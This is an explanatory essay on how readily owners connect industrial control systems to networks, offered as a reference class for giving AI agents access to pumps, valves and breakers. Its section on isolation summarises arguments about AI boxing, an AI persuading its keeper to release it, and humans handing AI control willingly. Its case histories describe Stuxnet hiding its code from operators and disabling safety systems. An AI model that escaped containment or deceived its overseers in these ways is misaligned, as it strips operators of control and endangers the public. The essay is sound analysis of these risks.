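# Base rates for giving automated systems network access to physical infrastructure

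## Control systems, actuators and what counts as access

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers and software that run a physical process such as pumping water or switching power. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which includes any hardware or software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the heating and door locks of an office block. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its 2023 guide to OT security that engineers traditionally designed these systems to run without connections to external networks. Over several decades, their owners connected many of them to company networks, to suppliers and sometimes directly to the public internet, although specialists had described the risks.

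That history bears on the newer question of how readily the owners of pumps, valves and circuit breakers will let AI agents reach them. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, including tools that act on other systems. The answer depends a good deal on what "reach" means, as the path of a single command through a water works illustrates.

### One command, from screen to pump

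The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a scaled-down purification plant that researchers use to study attacks and defences. It makes up to five gallons of drinking water a minute in six stages. In the first stage, a motorised valve lets raw water into a tank, a flow meter measures the flow, and a pump labelled P-101 moves the water through chemical dosing towards the filters (*Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020).

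Suppose an operator wants to start pump P-101. She clicks on it in a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen used to watch a process and change its settings. The HMI software then sends a short message across the plant network, not to the pump itself but to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment according to a stored program. In Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol, such a message amounts to "write this value at this memory address".

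The PLC repeatedly reads the sensors, works through its program's logic and sets the outputs. On the next pass, it reads the new value and, if the other conditions hold (for example, the tank is not nearly empty), switches on the output that leads to the pump's motor. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into a physical change. Valves and circuit breakers are also actuators. As the water moves, the flow reading rises and the new figure appears on the screen. NIST calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop, and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

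The operator chooses a set point, meaning a target value, and most of the time the PLC holds the process to it without further input. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes the logic for a simplified SWaT with two tanks. When the first tank is low, its PLC turns on the pumps and closes the valve leading to the second tank. When the level is in the middle range, it leaves the pumps off and opens or closes that valve on request from the second tank's PLC, which sends "open" when its tank is low and "close" when it is high. The two PLCs can move water this way all night without an operator in the control room.

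This is closed-loop control, in which software reads sensors and sets actuators without a person approving each action. Control engineers use the phrase more broadly, for any system in which the output feeds back into the input. NIST points out that some processes need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably supply. Automatic action on physical equipment is old and ordinary, and it is tolerable in a case like the two tanks because the rules are few, fixed in advance and easy for an engineer to check.

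### The layers of a plant network, and the ways in

Engineers usually describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels by their distance from the physical process.

| Level | What sits there | In a water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Flow meters, valves, pumps |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC for each treatment stage |
| 2 | Supervision of the process | HMIs and the central monitoring software |
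| 3 | Site-wide operations | The historian (a database of past readings), engineering workstations |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, accounts, company reporting |

The central monitoring software at level 2 is usually called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. In a utility with distant pumping stations, it polls the equipment at regular intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and sends new set points when an operator requests them.

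The model also serves as a security plan. NIST advises firewall rules that allow each level to communicate only with adjacent levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot address a PLC at level 1. Many designs add a "demilitarised zone" (DMZ) between the business and control networks, where the two sides can exchange data without a direct connection. Real plants follow the scheme more loosely, even SWaT, a research plant whose whole purpose is security. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) describes SWaT as divided on the Purdue pattern. But *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) shows the PLCs, the SCADA server, the HMI and the historian on one network, with a single industrial firewall between them and everything else, including internet-connected devices.

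In practice, outside links enter wherever somebody needed one, though the diagram shows them coming in at the top and passing down through every checkpoint. NIST mentions that remote field sites often have their own modem or wide-area link so that staff can diagnose and repair equipment from a distance. These links enter near the bottom of the model. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes several ways an attacker might get in. The PLC may be directly reachable from the internet. If it is hidden, the HMI that commands it may still be exposed, and the intruder can then use the operator's own controls. An intruder may also break into the office network and look for a workstation connected to both that network and the control system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has had to tell water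 utilities to route remote access through a gateway or a virtual private network (an encrypted link that requires a login) rather than directly to the PLC.

A network path is any route, direct or through other computers, by which data can travel between an outside network and a controller. An air gap is the absence of any such path. A device is exposed if it answers connections from any address on the public internet, which is a much narrower condition than having a path. Rodda and Mavroudis found nearly 70,000 exposed OT devices worldwide, but a scan like theirs cannot detect a PLC two hops behind an office laptop.

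### Four levels of access

People who say that a system "has access to" a pump may mean any of four things.

1. **A network path exists.** A maintenance workstation has one cable to the office network and another to the control network. Perhaps nobody meant to grant anything to anyone, but a route is there.
2. **Data can be read.** CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which agencies from six other countries co-signed, gives the example of a machine-learning system that takes in equipment data on a read-only basis and recommends when to schedule maintenance.
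3. **The system has write access**, the ability to change a setting, command or program on a controller. A rail control centre that passes an operator's commands out to the signals along the line has it.
4. **The system acts without approval of each action.** In the rail example that NIST describes, the same control software also issues commands by itself when conditions call for them, such as stopping a train before it enters a flooded section.

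The rail case is useful because the last two levels have identical wiring and differ only in whether a decision passes through a person before it reaches the signal. A firewall diagram will not show that difference.

At the lower levels, read access may also give write access. Modbus has no authentication, so anyone with a network path to a Modbus PLC may be able to write to it as well as read from it, whatever the owner intended. A unidirectional gateway, or data diode, is hardware that passes data one way only, so a plant can send readings to an analyst without letting commands back in by that route. CISA recommends a similar approach for AI, which is to push data out of the control network and grant no persistent access inward. An owner can therefore let an AI system read data without letting it write, though this requires extra equipment and is less convenient.

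Approval is harder to define than write access. An operator who confirms two hundred recommendations a shift and has never rejected one still formally approves each action. Whether that should count as the third level or the fourth is partly subjective. The definition here follows the formal arrangement, because that is what outsiders can observe.

### The dispute over isolation

For years, people who doubted that advanced AI would be dangerous argued that it could be kept locked up. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded a version of this argument in 2002, in which someone proposes "sealed hardware" with a single communications channel to the programmers. The idea is usually called boxing, and LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* points to papers that worked out strategies for it. Yudkowsky replied at the time that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its keeper into letting it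 out. He tested this in role-played chats with volunteers, which he classed as anecdotal evidence. Both sides assumed that someone would isolate the AI in the first place.

Much later, Steven Pinker (2019) made a related complaint in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*. He accused those who fear AI of "imagining outlandish technologies without obvious safeguards" and then announcing that safeguards are necessary. He assumes that competent engineers would supply them as a matter of course.

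Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now think developers were never going to keep AI in a box. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?" with "They won't." They argue that an AI that cannot affect the world is "safe, but useless", and that developers are building AI because they want it to affect the world. They note that AI companies have since connected their models to the internet, let them run code, and given them access to people's email.

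*Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues that powerful AI will not need to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the essay in a series that speaks for individual authors. Competition drives the handover in the essay's account. For example, if two investment firms have equally good trading AIs that outperform human traders, the firm that executes every recommendation unchecked will make far more money than the firm whose team checks each one. Going back is then painful, since a hospital that saves twice as many patients with AI would lose the extra ones if it stopped using AI.

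This forecast has held up well for office software, but it has less support for physical equipment such as pumps than its confident wording implies. Nearly all the evidence in both pieces concerns software, where connecting a model takes an afternoon and most mistakes are reversible. The one clear case of machinery in the MIRI essay is Google's use of DeepMind's AI in 2016 to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and Google owned both the plant and the company that built the AI. The trading example also transfers badly, because a town's water works has no rival that could take its customers by acting faster.

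The contrary expectation, that operators will grant access slowly, is most persuasive for utilities. A utility is responsible for the water it supplies, and if an automatic system overdoses a chemical, the harm is local and physical, and investigators can trace it to a particular plant and decision. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that transport companies are held responsible for unsafe products because everyone can see whose vehicle crashed, while social media companies mostly are not because nobody can establish what their feeds caused. Among self-driving car firms, it reports, the cautious one prospered, while two with worse safety records closed or were sold. The essay expects systems to prove themselves in minor jobs long before anyone gives them consequential ones, and expects regulators to enforce that sequence. Where a process needs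 superhuman speed, as in nuclear reactor control, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people stay in charge of the whole system.

NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. CISA describes all of this guidance as voluntary, so owners may not follow it.

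Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The Knight essay cites this as a reason why adoption in dangerous settings is slow. The example is awkward for the essay, because hospitals are cautious, liable and regulated, yet they used the model on patients before anyone had found the fault.

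The two camps are closer on the last level of access than their tone suggests. The Knight essay concedes that human approval of every action usually becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is roughly the point of MIRI's trading example. The essay relies on audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what a system may touch. The two camps still disagree about whether owners will keep those limits when loosening them would save money.

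### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and is used as a starting estimate for a new case. Suppose an office manager installs a fire door with a sign telling people to keep it shut, and wants to estimate whether they will prop it open. If 12 of the building's 30 other fire doors are wedged open, the base rate is 40%, which is a better starting point than the wording of the sign. But if the new door stands between the desks and the coffee machine, and eight of the ten doors most like it are wedged open, the estimate rises to 80%. The door is the same in both cases; the estimate changed because the reference class did, and no formula determines which class to use.

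Control systems are a good candidate reference class for AI access to machinery because the equipment is the same and the owners often are too. Those owners had to decide whether to connect the equipment to a network, with a recurring convenience in favor and a known but uncertain danger against. They made that choice many thousands of times, before and after attacks and with and without laws against connecting. The Knight essay instead uses the electrification of factories, where productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station. That case is a fair guide to how long a technology takes to raise productivity, but it is little help in judging whether people heed a warning. Critics can also object to the control-system comparison on the grounds that a modem is a poor stand-in for an AI agent.

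The class also has a practical defect, because calculating a rate requires the total number of control systems, and internet scans count only those reachable from the internet.

There is also much more evidence about some levels of access than others. There is plenty on network paths and a fair amount on write access, but a useful base rate for action without approval is hard to get. Nearly every PLC acts without approval, so a naive count would put the rate close to 100%, but owners allowed that for short programs that their engineers could read in full, and AI agents are not programs of that kind.

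## How control systems came to be connected, and what was known of the risk

Owners connected their control systems over about four decades, usually one link at a time and for a sensible reason. The first prominent official warning in the United States came in 1997, when large utilities were already connecting their control rooms to their office networks.

### From panels to the cloud

In the oldest plants, the controls were switches, dials and relays on a panel, wired straight to the equipment. Factories used to place workers around the building to watch and adjust each process by hand, as Representative Dan Lungren describes in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *SCADA Systems and the Terrorist Threat* (2007), the record of an October 2005 hearing. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) began to replace relay panels around 1970. Serial lines, which carry one bit after another between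 a few fixed devices, then let an operator read and command distant equipment from one desk. To interfere, an outsider still needed physical access to the building or the cable.

The protocols of the period were designed for private cables. A command in Modbus, which the PLC maker Modicon published in 1979, contains a device address, a code for the operation (6 means "write one value"), a memory location, the new value, and a checksum that lets the receiver detect a message garbled by electrical noise. Nothing in the message proves who sent it. This was fine on a private cable, because only the control room's machine was at the other end.

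Dial-up modems were the first common way to reach control systems from outside. They let a supplier's engineer diagnose a fault at a distant pumping station by telephone instead of driving there. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, said that organisations often left these modems open for maintenance and status checks, and that weak, shared or missing passwords were reportedly common. Hackers could find the modems with war dialers, programs that ring one number after another and record where a modem answers. William Rush, a physicist at the Gas Technology Institute, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that many controllers at unstaffed sites had "maintenance ports" through which a caller could change critical settings, open valves or load new firmware. Someone who had the phone number for one of those sites might need little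 else to get write access.

Researchers at the Department of Energy and in industry described how an intruder might dial in and damage electrical equipment. GAO repeats their scenario and labels it speculation. The intruder lowers the trip setting on some circuit breakers from 500 amperes to 200, so that ordinary demand trips them and the power shifts to neighbouring lines. The intruder also raises the settings on those lines to 900 amperes, so their breakers stay closed while the extra current damages the transformers.

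During the 1990s, manufacturers and owners began moving from proprietary equipment to Ethernet, internet protocols and Microsoft Windows, which were cheaper and performed better. They kept the old commands almost unchanged. For example, Modbus TCP, introduced in 1999, puts the same operation code, memory location and value inside an ordinary internet packet. Earlier systems had relied on private cables for protection, and the new protocol added no safeguard to replace them.

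Standard parts also ended what K.P. Ananth of the Idaho National Laboratory, another witness before the House Committee on Homeland Security, called "security through obscurity". He cited an estimate that more than 90% of the major suppliers had put their manuals online. According to GAO, security experts were by then saying that someone with very little knowledge of control systems could get in with a port scanner (a program that looks for computers accepting connections) and a factory manual containing the default password. Owners could not simply install office defences, because some controllers still ran on the Intel 8088, a processor from 1979, and many had too little speed and memory for encryption. Suppliers often insisted on approving every software patch, and a typical system stayed in service for about 20 years.

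Links to the office network gave managers live production figures and let engineers monitor and control the process from different parts of the company. Large firms had these links early. *Critical Foundations* (1997), the report of the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, includes diagrams of an electric utility and an oil and gas company in which the SCADA system already connects to business computers. The oil and gas diagram also shows an internet server. Firewalls were supposed to separate the control and office networks. Samuel Varnado of Sandia National Laboratories, whose staff had been testing control systems for over ten years, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that owners sometimes configured the firewalls badly and that connections for contractors and maintenance staff often bypassed them.

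Cellular modems and cloud services connected more equipment, mostly in the 2000s and 2010s. A cellular modem puts a remote pump online for the price of a phone contract, with no cable to lay. If the carrier gives the modem a public address and the installer adds no filter, the controller behind it may be reachable from the internet. With a cloud service, the equipment opens an outgoing connection to the supplier's server, which lets the owner check a boiler from a phone. Most firewalls allow outgoing connections, so the owner doesn't have to allow incoming ones, and a scan from outside will not find the link.

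### What the official warnings told owners

The 1997 commission warned that the energy industry's growing use of SCADA made it easier to cause serious damage by computer, and that links between business and operational networks added to the weakness. It also listed the water industry's increasing reliance on SCADA as a vulnerability. The Congressional Research Service (2003) later quoted for Congress a passage in which the commission named "disgruntled insiders and saboteurs" as the people most likely to find these systems attractive.

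However, the commission found "no evidence of an impending cyber attack" that could have a debilitating effect, and its main proposal was that companies and government agencies share information. The head of a utility who read the whole report could reasonably have concluded that there was time to address the risk.

The evidence was also thinner than later summaries suggest. In a 1997 military exercise called Eligible Receiver, a government team broke into many unclassified Defense Department networks, but the attacks on power companies were scripted. According to the commission, the organisers announced incidents and the players reacted as if they were real. Seven years later, GAO wrote that National Security Agency staff had shown during the exercise how to penetrate the control systems of companies supplying power to military bases. GAO may have had details that the commission left out,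 but the commission, writing within months of the exercise, did not mention anyone reaching a real circuit breaker.

Later warnings were more practical. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2002) listed the routes an intruder might use: wireless links, direct access to the computers, maintenance modems and the internet. GAO listed much the same routes in 2004. It also named remedies that owners could already buy, including firewalls and a separate network segment for the controls, so by then an owner who read the documents had enough information to act.

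At the 2005 hearing, Varnado told the House Committee on Homeland Security that SCADA systems were "the soft underbelly" of infrastructure protection, and that Sandia had shown it was possible to turn out the lights in most major American cities. Rush mentioned a team of experts who got into one system within 15 minutes. Both men were asking Congress to fund work in their field, so their claims deserve somewhat less weight. Their most dramatic example, the 1982 explosion of a Soviet pipeline supposedly caused by sabotaged software, came from a single memoir by a former US Air Force Secretary. In *Fully Operational*, her testimony to Congress on the Stuxnet attack, the journalist Kim Zetter (2025) does not credit the pipeline story and treats Stuxnet as the first known case of code designed to damage equipment. In 2005, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, was less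 worried about the near term because he thought terrorists would find explosives easier for the moment.

Rush had brought a partial remedy, a box costing about $500 that makes commands hard to forge by encrypting them on slow telephone and serial links. Work on the standard behind it had stopped that May when federal funding ran out, and one of the three manufacturers that had committed to build the boxes had given up.

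### Four early cases

In 2000, a former employee of an Australian software company used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of the sewage system in Maroochy, Australia, after the local government turned him down for a job. GAO reports that he did this as many as 46 times over two months, releasing about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks. The equipment could not distinguish his signals from the utility's own. The system was not connected to the internet, and Paller cited the case to the House Committee on Homeland Security in answer to people who think such systems are safe.

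In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's firewall blocked it at first. Varnado told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it then came in over a high-speed link from a contractor's unsecured network, spread from the plant's business network to its operations network, and copied itself so fast that it clogged the traffic there. A system that monitored safety readings went down for nearly five hours, and the plant's process computer for about six. No disaster followed, because the plant was offline for maintenance and had analogue instruments as a backup. Microsoft had released a patch against Slammer six months earlier. Nobody had aimed the worm at a power station, and according to GAO it reportedly also disrupted the control networks of at least five other utilities.

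In the 2007 **Aurora generator test**, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory experimented on a diesel generator of about two megawatts. A generator that feeds a grid has to turn in step with it. The engineers sent commands that opened the circuit breaker between the two, let the generator drift out of step for a moment, and closed the breaker again, which wrenched the heavy rotor back into line. After a few repetitions the machine was shaking, smoking and beyond use. The breaker had worked as designed each time, and only the timing was wrong. Until then, nobody had publicly shown that commands alone could wreck large electrical machinery, and some people had doubted it.

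Attackers wrote the Stuxnet worm to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. Zetter dates the first infection there to late 2007 and the worm's discovery to 2010. Stuxnet looked for a particular number and model of Siemens PLCs, along with other specific equipment, and left every other system undamaged. On finding its target, the first version recorded normal readings for 30 days. It then closed the exit valves on some centrifuges for up to two hours, trapping the gas that flowed in. Meanwhile, it showed operators the recorded readings and disabled the safety system that should have shut the centrifuges down.

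The second version changed the centrifuges' speed. It raised the drive frequency from 1,064 hertz to 1,400 for 15 minutes, and 13 days later dropped it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, which let the separated uranium mix again. If engineers inspected a PLC's program, Stuxnet removed its code from the copy they saw. Natanz had no direct internet connection, and according to Zetter the attackers needed an insider to carry the code in.

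Of the four, only Davis-Besse depended on a link to an outside network. The Maroochy attacker needed a radio channel he could reach from outside the fence, but a radio system that connects only to its own pumps can be strictly air-gapped and still accept commands from an outsider. The Aurora attack depended on the command to the breaker, which could come over a network or from a laptop plugged in at the substation. Stuxnet crossed an air gap with human help. Cutting every connection to other networks would certainly have prevented one of the four, so it is wrong to cite them all as proof of what happens when people put machinery online.

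These attacks prove that software and remote commands can move real equipment in harmful ways, but the argument for isolation also depends on how many people could carry out such an attack. Very few people both hold a grudge against a sewage works and know how its radios operate, and fewer still have the resources to build Stuxnet. An open connection lets an attacker reach the equipment without an accomplice or a visit to the site. It also exposes the equipment to anyone who finds the connection and to worms that spread indiscriminately.

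### Who knew

Many control systems were connected before the warnings about the risk, although people who write about this history often say that owners connected them "despite known risks". Rush put the working life of a SCADA system at 10 to 20 years, so a modem that a utility installed in 1992 could easily have been in use when he testified in 2005. If its owner made any decision about it after the warnings, it was to leave the modem in place, which takes much less disregard for danger than installing one at that point would have.

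Government agencies and the national laboratories certainly knew of the risk by 1997. Some large companies did too, since the commission had members from Pacific Gas and Electric, AT&T and IBM. By 2005 the Idaho laboratory had presented its findings to more than 230 people from 100 major companies and other organisations that used SCADA. The trade press reported the risk to control engineers, for example in Control Global's *Control Systems Vulnerable to Cyberterrorism, Says GAO*.

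Suppliers had been warned of the risk, but many did not believe the warnings. Several told GAO that the industry considered the threat low because there had been no reports of significant disruption from attacks on American control systems. But nobody had a formal process for collecting such reports, which made their absence weaker evidence of a low threat. This gap in information lasted for years. Robert Lee (2018) testified to a Senate committee, in *The Industrial Cyber Threat Landscape*, that the most common way into industrial networks in the government's yearly incident figures was always "unknown".

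Warnings that reached a company may not have reached the right person there. Security staff followed news of attacks but looked after the office computers, while the engineers who ran the plant cared mainly about keeping it running. Experts told GAO that the two groups did not always understand each other's needs. Professional security researchers were not much better informed, because, according to Zetter, they had largely ignored industrial control systems before Stuxnet.

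The evidence about small utilities is indirect, but most of it suggests they were unaware of the risk. Varnado told the House Committee on Homeland Security that most owners and operators of critical infrastructure had "only a passing knowledge" of what attackers could do. By then the Idaho laboratory had shown live attacks to about 460 people and taught courses to about 350, while the country had roughly 50,000 community water systems. The Department of Homeland Security had two employees and 35 contractors working on control systems and had held its first awareness workshop that May.

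Thirteen years later, Lee knew of small electric cooperatives and water utilities "where not even the basics of security have been attempted". He runs a company that sells security for industrial networks, so he has a reason to notice such places. A utility can also know about a danger and do nothing because it lacks money or has more urgent problems. None of these witnesses had surveyed small utilities about what they had read.

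A contractor who fitted a modem at a town's sewage pumping station knew that it would answer calls from anywhere, because the customer was paying for remote access. He probably also knew that the default password was in the manual. He is much less likely to have known that strangers dialled thousands of numbers in search of modems, or to have believed that any of them would be interested in the pumping station. It would be odd to expect him to understand the risk better if security professionals had barely looked at these systems.

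"Despite published risks" is therefore accurate for nearly any American owner who added a connection after 1997. "Despite known risks" is fair for federal agencies, suppliers and many large utilities, at least from about 2004. An open modem at a small water works is weak evidence that people disregard warnings, because the owner may never have received one. It is better evidence that publishing a risk in Washington does little by itself to stop people from connecting things. Buyers of AI agents seem more comparable to the large utilities and suppliers, because few of them today can have missed the news that AI makes mistakes.

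The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams and power plants in 17 western states, knew of the risk and acted on it. Larry Todd, who had been its head of security until shortly before the hearing, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the bureau kept its SCADA systems off the internet and tested regularly to make sure. It also kept them separate from its office networks in all but the most unusual situations. Unlike a small town, it had operators on duty around the clock at its main control centres and outside inspectors to check its work. Todd said the bureau had felt "a basic distrust of the system itself" for 20 years. It let SCADA run the smaller gates that feed the turbines, because the river channel could carry the water even with all of them fully open. The spillway gates could release more water than the channel could hold, so the bureau never connected them to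 SCADA.

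## Why operators connect equipment

The Bureau of Reclamation could keep its dams off the internet partly because it had operators at its main control centres day and night. Most owners of pumps and valves have far fewer staff, and a remote link saves them money every week.

### What a connection saves

One of the few itemised public estimates concerns Salmon, a small city in Idaho that wanted a SCADA system for its wastewater plant. In the State of Idaho SRF Loan Program's *Clean Water State Revolving Fund FY12 Green Project Reserve* (2014), engineers calculated that remote control would spare one employee a daily six-mile trip, saving $8,750 a year in labour and $850 in travel. They added $2,000 for electricity because the new controllers would switch some pumps on and off less often, though that saving needs no outside link. The system cost $75,000 and would pay for itself in six and a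 half years. The engineers included nothing for security or the cost of an attack, and a public lender accepted the business case without those costs. The city may still have considered the risk, since the estimate was meant to show that the project qualified for a green funding category.

Remote monitoring saves more travel when sites are farther apart. After a wildfire in 2015, the Cobb Area Water District in California absorbed nine neighbouring districts and had 18 sites to check instead of five, some more than ten miles apart. According to Samsara's *Cobb Area Water District achieves remote monitoring*, the daily drives to read tank levels became unsustainable. AVEVA reports that its SCADA system returns $300,000 a year in Long Beach, which has 487,000 residents. Both companies were describing their own customers, and dissatisfied customers rarely appear in such case studies.

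Where the staff is very small, a network link can reduce the need for more workers as well as for travel. Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents and two people in its public works department. It was one of more than 30 places in the state whose water systems attackers targeted on 26 and 27 July 2026, in what *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (Vicens, 2026) describes as a coordinated attack. The town then took its treatment plant off the internet. In the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026), the mayor says that nobody can now change the treatment without being "physically there inside the plant" and that another employee would strain the budget.

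Suppliers' engineers also want remote access, as they did when they used dial-up modems, and the owner often has nobody else who can service the equipment. In *Security Economics and Critical National Infrastructure* (2009), Anderson and Fuloria estimated that a company building a power station or refinery is typically locked into its control-system vendor for at least 25 years. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026) describes vendor connections for maintenance and upgrades as part of day-to-day operations. The company sells security for such connections, but its description matches what the government agencies report.

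Managers want production data for planning and analysis, and maintenance staff want it for predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to find a failing part before it breaks. For example, a pump that draws more current than usual to move the same amount of water may have a blockage or a worn bearing. Cobb's operators got a history of voltage and current for this purpose. Both uses need only read access, but suppliers often sell monitoring and control together, as Samsara did at Cobb, so an owner who mainly wants the readings may get write access as well.

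In 2020 the pandemic added another reason. Employers wanted fewer people in the same room, and an outbreak in a control room would be especially disruptive because few others can do the work. Some plants needed a remote link that spring to keep running at all. Reliable figures for how many plants added links that year, or later removed them, are hard to find. But owners had reason to keep the links after the emergency, because they had already paid for the equipment and it still saved trips.

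Meanwhile, connecting equipment became cheaper. Nichols (2018), in *Reducing the Cost of Water Operations With SCADA*, wrote that traditional systems had been out of reach for many small towns until cloud hosting and cellular links made them cheaper and simpler. Federal loans also helped. *Investing in Intelligent Technology* (2024), a brochure from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counts 179 wastewater projects with "intelligent" technology that a federal loan programme financed between 2013 and 2023. About 63% were SCADA systems, and 46% were in communities of 10,000 people or fewer. EPA found the projects by keyword search, and some may have no link beyond the plant's own sites. The loans can pay for internet equipment but not for the monthly bill. The brochure also warns utilities that cyber risk is real for systems of every size.

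### Connections that no owner chose

Many owners never decided to expose their equipment to the internet. Suppose a town hires an integrator, a contractor who assembles a control system from several manufacturers' parts, to automate a distant well. The well has no cable connection, so the integrator connects the PLC to a cellular modem. He sets the modem to pass incoming traffic to the PLC so that he can correct the program from his office, and he keeps the factory password so that nobody gets locked out. At the handover, the pump works and the tank level appears on the operator's screen. The PLC is now exposed to the internet, although the council only approved a "telemetry upgrade".

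This example is invented, but each step in it is common enough to worry the authorities. CISA warned in July 2026 that attackers were reaching PLCs through cellular modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed, and that even well-run utilities might have no record of them. Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) reports that many of the PLCs attacked that month were connected directly to such modems, with no firewall or gateway in between. The manufacturer can also be at fault. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, by CISA and its partners, lists a product's default configuration among the sources of dangerous settings. Umbelino's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* describes new installations that appear online with their factory passwords and unencrypted protocols.

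Manufacturers also add connections that nobody requested. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of a transformer with Bluetooth and a web server, so that an engineer can read the meter from his truck when it rains. Equipment is now installed so quickly that there is little time to notice these connections. Samsara's *Woodmen Hills Metropolitan District achieves reliable, scalable water and wastewater operations* describes moving 17 wells, filtration plants and transfer stations to a cloud system in one day. The controllers arrived with cellular service already set up, and the operators could adjust pumps and chlorine dosing through them. That system may well be secure, but a district that buys one relies on the supplier for nearly every decision about who can access the chlorine controls.

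An owner who doesn't know about a link is also hard to warn. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) explains that cellular service may be the only option at unstaffed pump houses and wells. It also reports that roughly 70% of exposed hosts have addresses on consumer or mobile networks, and that an address's registration often identifies only the phone company. A researcher who finds the PLC can alert the carrier, but the carrier has no authority over it.

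The integrator's incentives differ from the owner's. Remote access saves him the drive to the well when something needs fixing, while the town bears most of the loss if an attacker gets in. He would have to be unusually conscientious to spend an unpaid afternoon configuring a gateway that the customer hasn't requested and can't see.

These accidental links count towards the base rate for network paths, but they are poor evidence of how much risk owners will knowingly accept. CISA and its partners also say that many operators and contractors make "risk-based tradeoffs" over remote access, which implies that somebody weighed the danger. Nobody has a good estimate of what share of links are accidental and what share reflect a deliberate tradeoff.

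### The decision rule

An owner who does weigh the danger can compare three quantities. Let S be the yearly saving from the connection, after paying for the equipment. Let p be the yearly chance that the connection leads to a damaging attack, and L the loss that the operator itself would suffer. Connecting pays when

S > p × L

which is the same as saying that p is below S ÷ L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small utility saves $15,000 a year by connecting its equipment and would lose $200,000 in an attack, mostly on overtime, contractors and new controllers. Connecting makes sense for the utility unless it expects the chance of a damaging attack to exceed 7.5% a year, or about one attack in 13 years. If the full loss to society is $5 million, including closed restaurants, missed work and illness, the same saving gives a threshold of 0.3% a year, or one attack in about 333 years.

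When p is between 0.3% and 7.5%, connecting benefits the utility but leaves society as a whole worse off. If p is 2%, for example, the utility expects to lose $4,000 a year to attacks, for a net gain of $11,000. Society's expected loss is $100,000, which leaves it $85,000 worse off. Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality.

The real value of p is very uncertain. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems (Akoto, 2026, *How hackers attack municipal water systems*). CISA counted more than 100 water and wastewater systems that attackers targeted in July 2026, though eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* points out that this is not a count of successful breaches or of separate utilities. If each was a damaging attack on a different utility, and there were no others that year,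 the average risk would be about 0.07%, low enough for even society to favour connecting. But most of those 152,000 systems may have had no exposed controller. If only 5,000 had one (again an invented figure), the risk to each would be 2%, which is in the range where the utility's interest conflicts with society's.

Few small owners can do this calculation with any confidence, because they can read S off the overtime sheet but have almost no evidence for estimating p. Anderson and Fuloria noted that the usual method, multiplying a loss by its frequency, needs a history of losses to produce hard numbers, and that too few attacks on control systems had been documented to provide one. They also thought that many owners had gone online to save money without realising that their systems had become insecure. An owner who doesn't realise this is in effect setting p to zero, so any saving seems to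 justify the connection.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre produced with agencies from six other countries, asks owners to write a business case before making any connection. The business case should state why the connection is necessary, what benefit it brings, what harm a compromise could do and which senior person owns the risk. A town that followed this advice would at least make the decision deliberately, but it wouldn't be required to count its neighbours' losses.

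### Losses that fall on other people

Anderson and Fuloria asked why governments should intervene when a company already has good reason to protect its own plant. Their answer was correlated failure, in which many plants fail at once. In their example, terrorists who blew up one oil refinery would cause $500 million in damage and $500 million in lost profits, which the company and its insurers could cope with. Destroying six refineries would lead to petrol rationing and a social cost of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. An oil company will therefore "make the fence high enough only for a $1bn single-incident loss", and the state may have to deal with the $100 billion risk. The figures are illustrative, and they didn't estimate how likely such an attack was.

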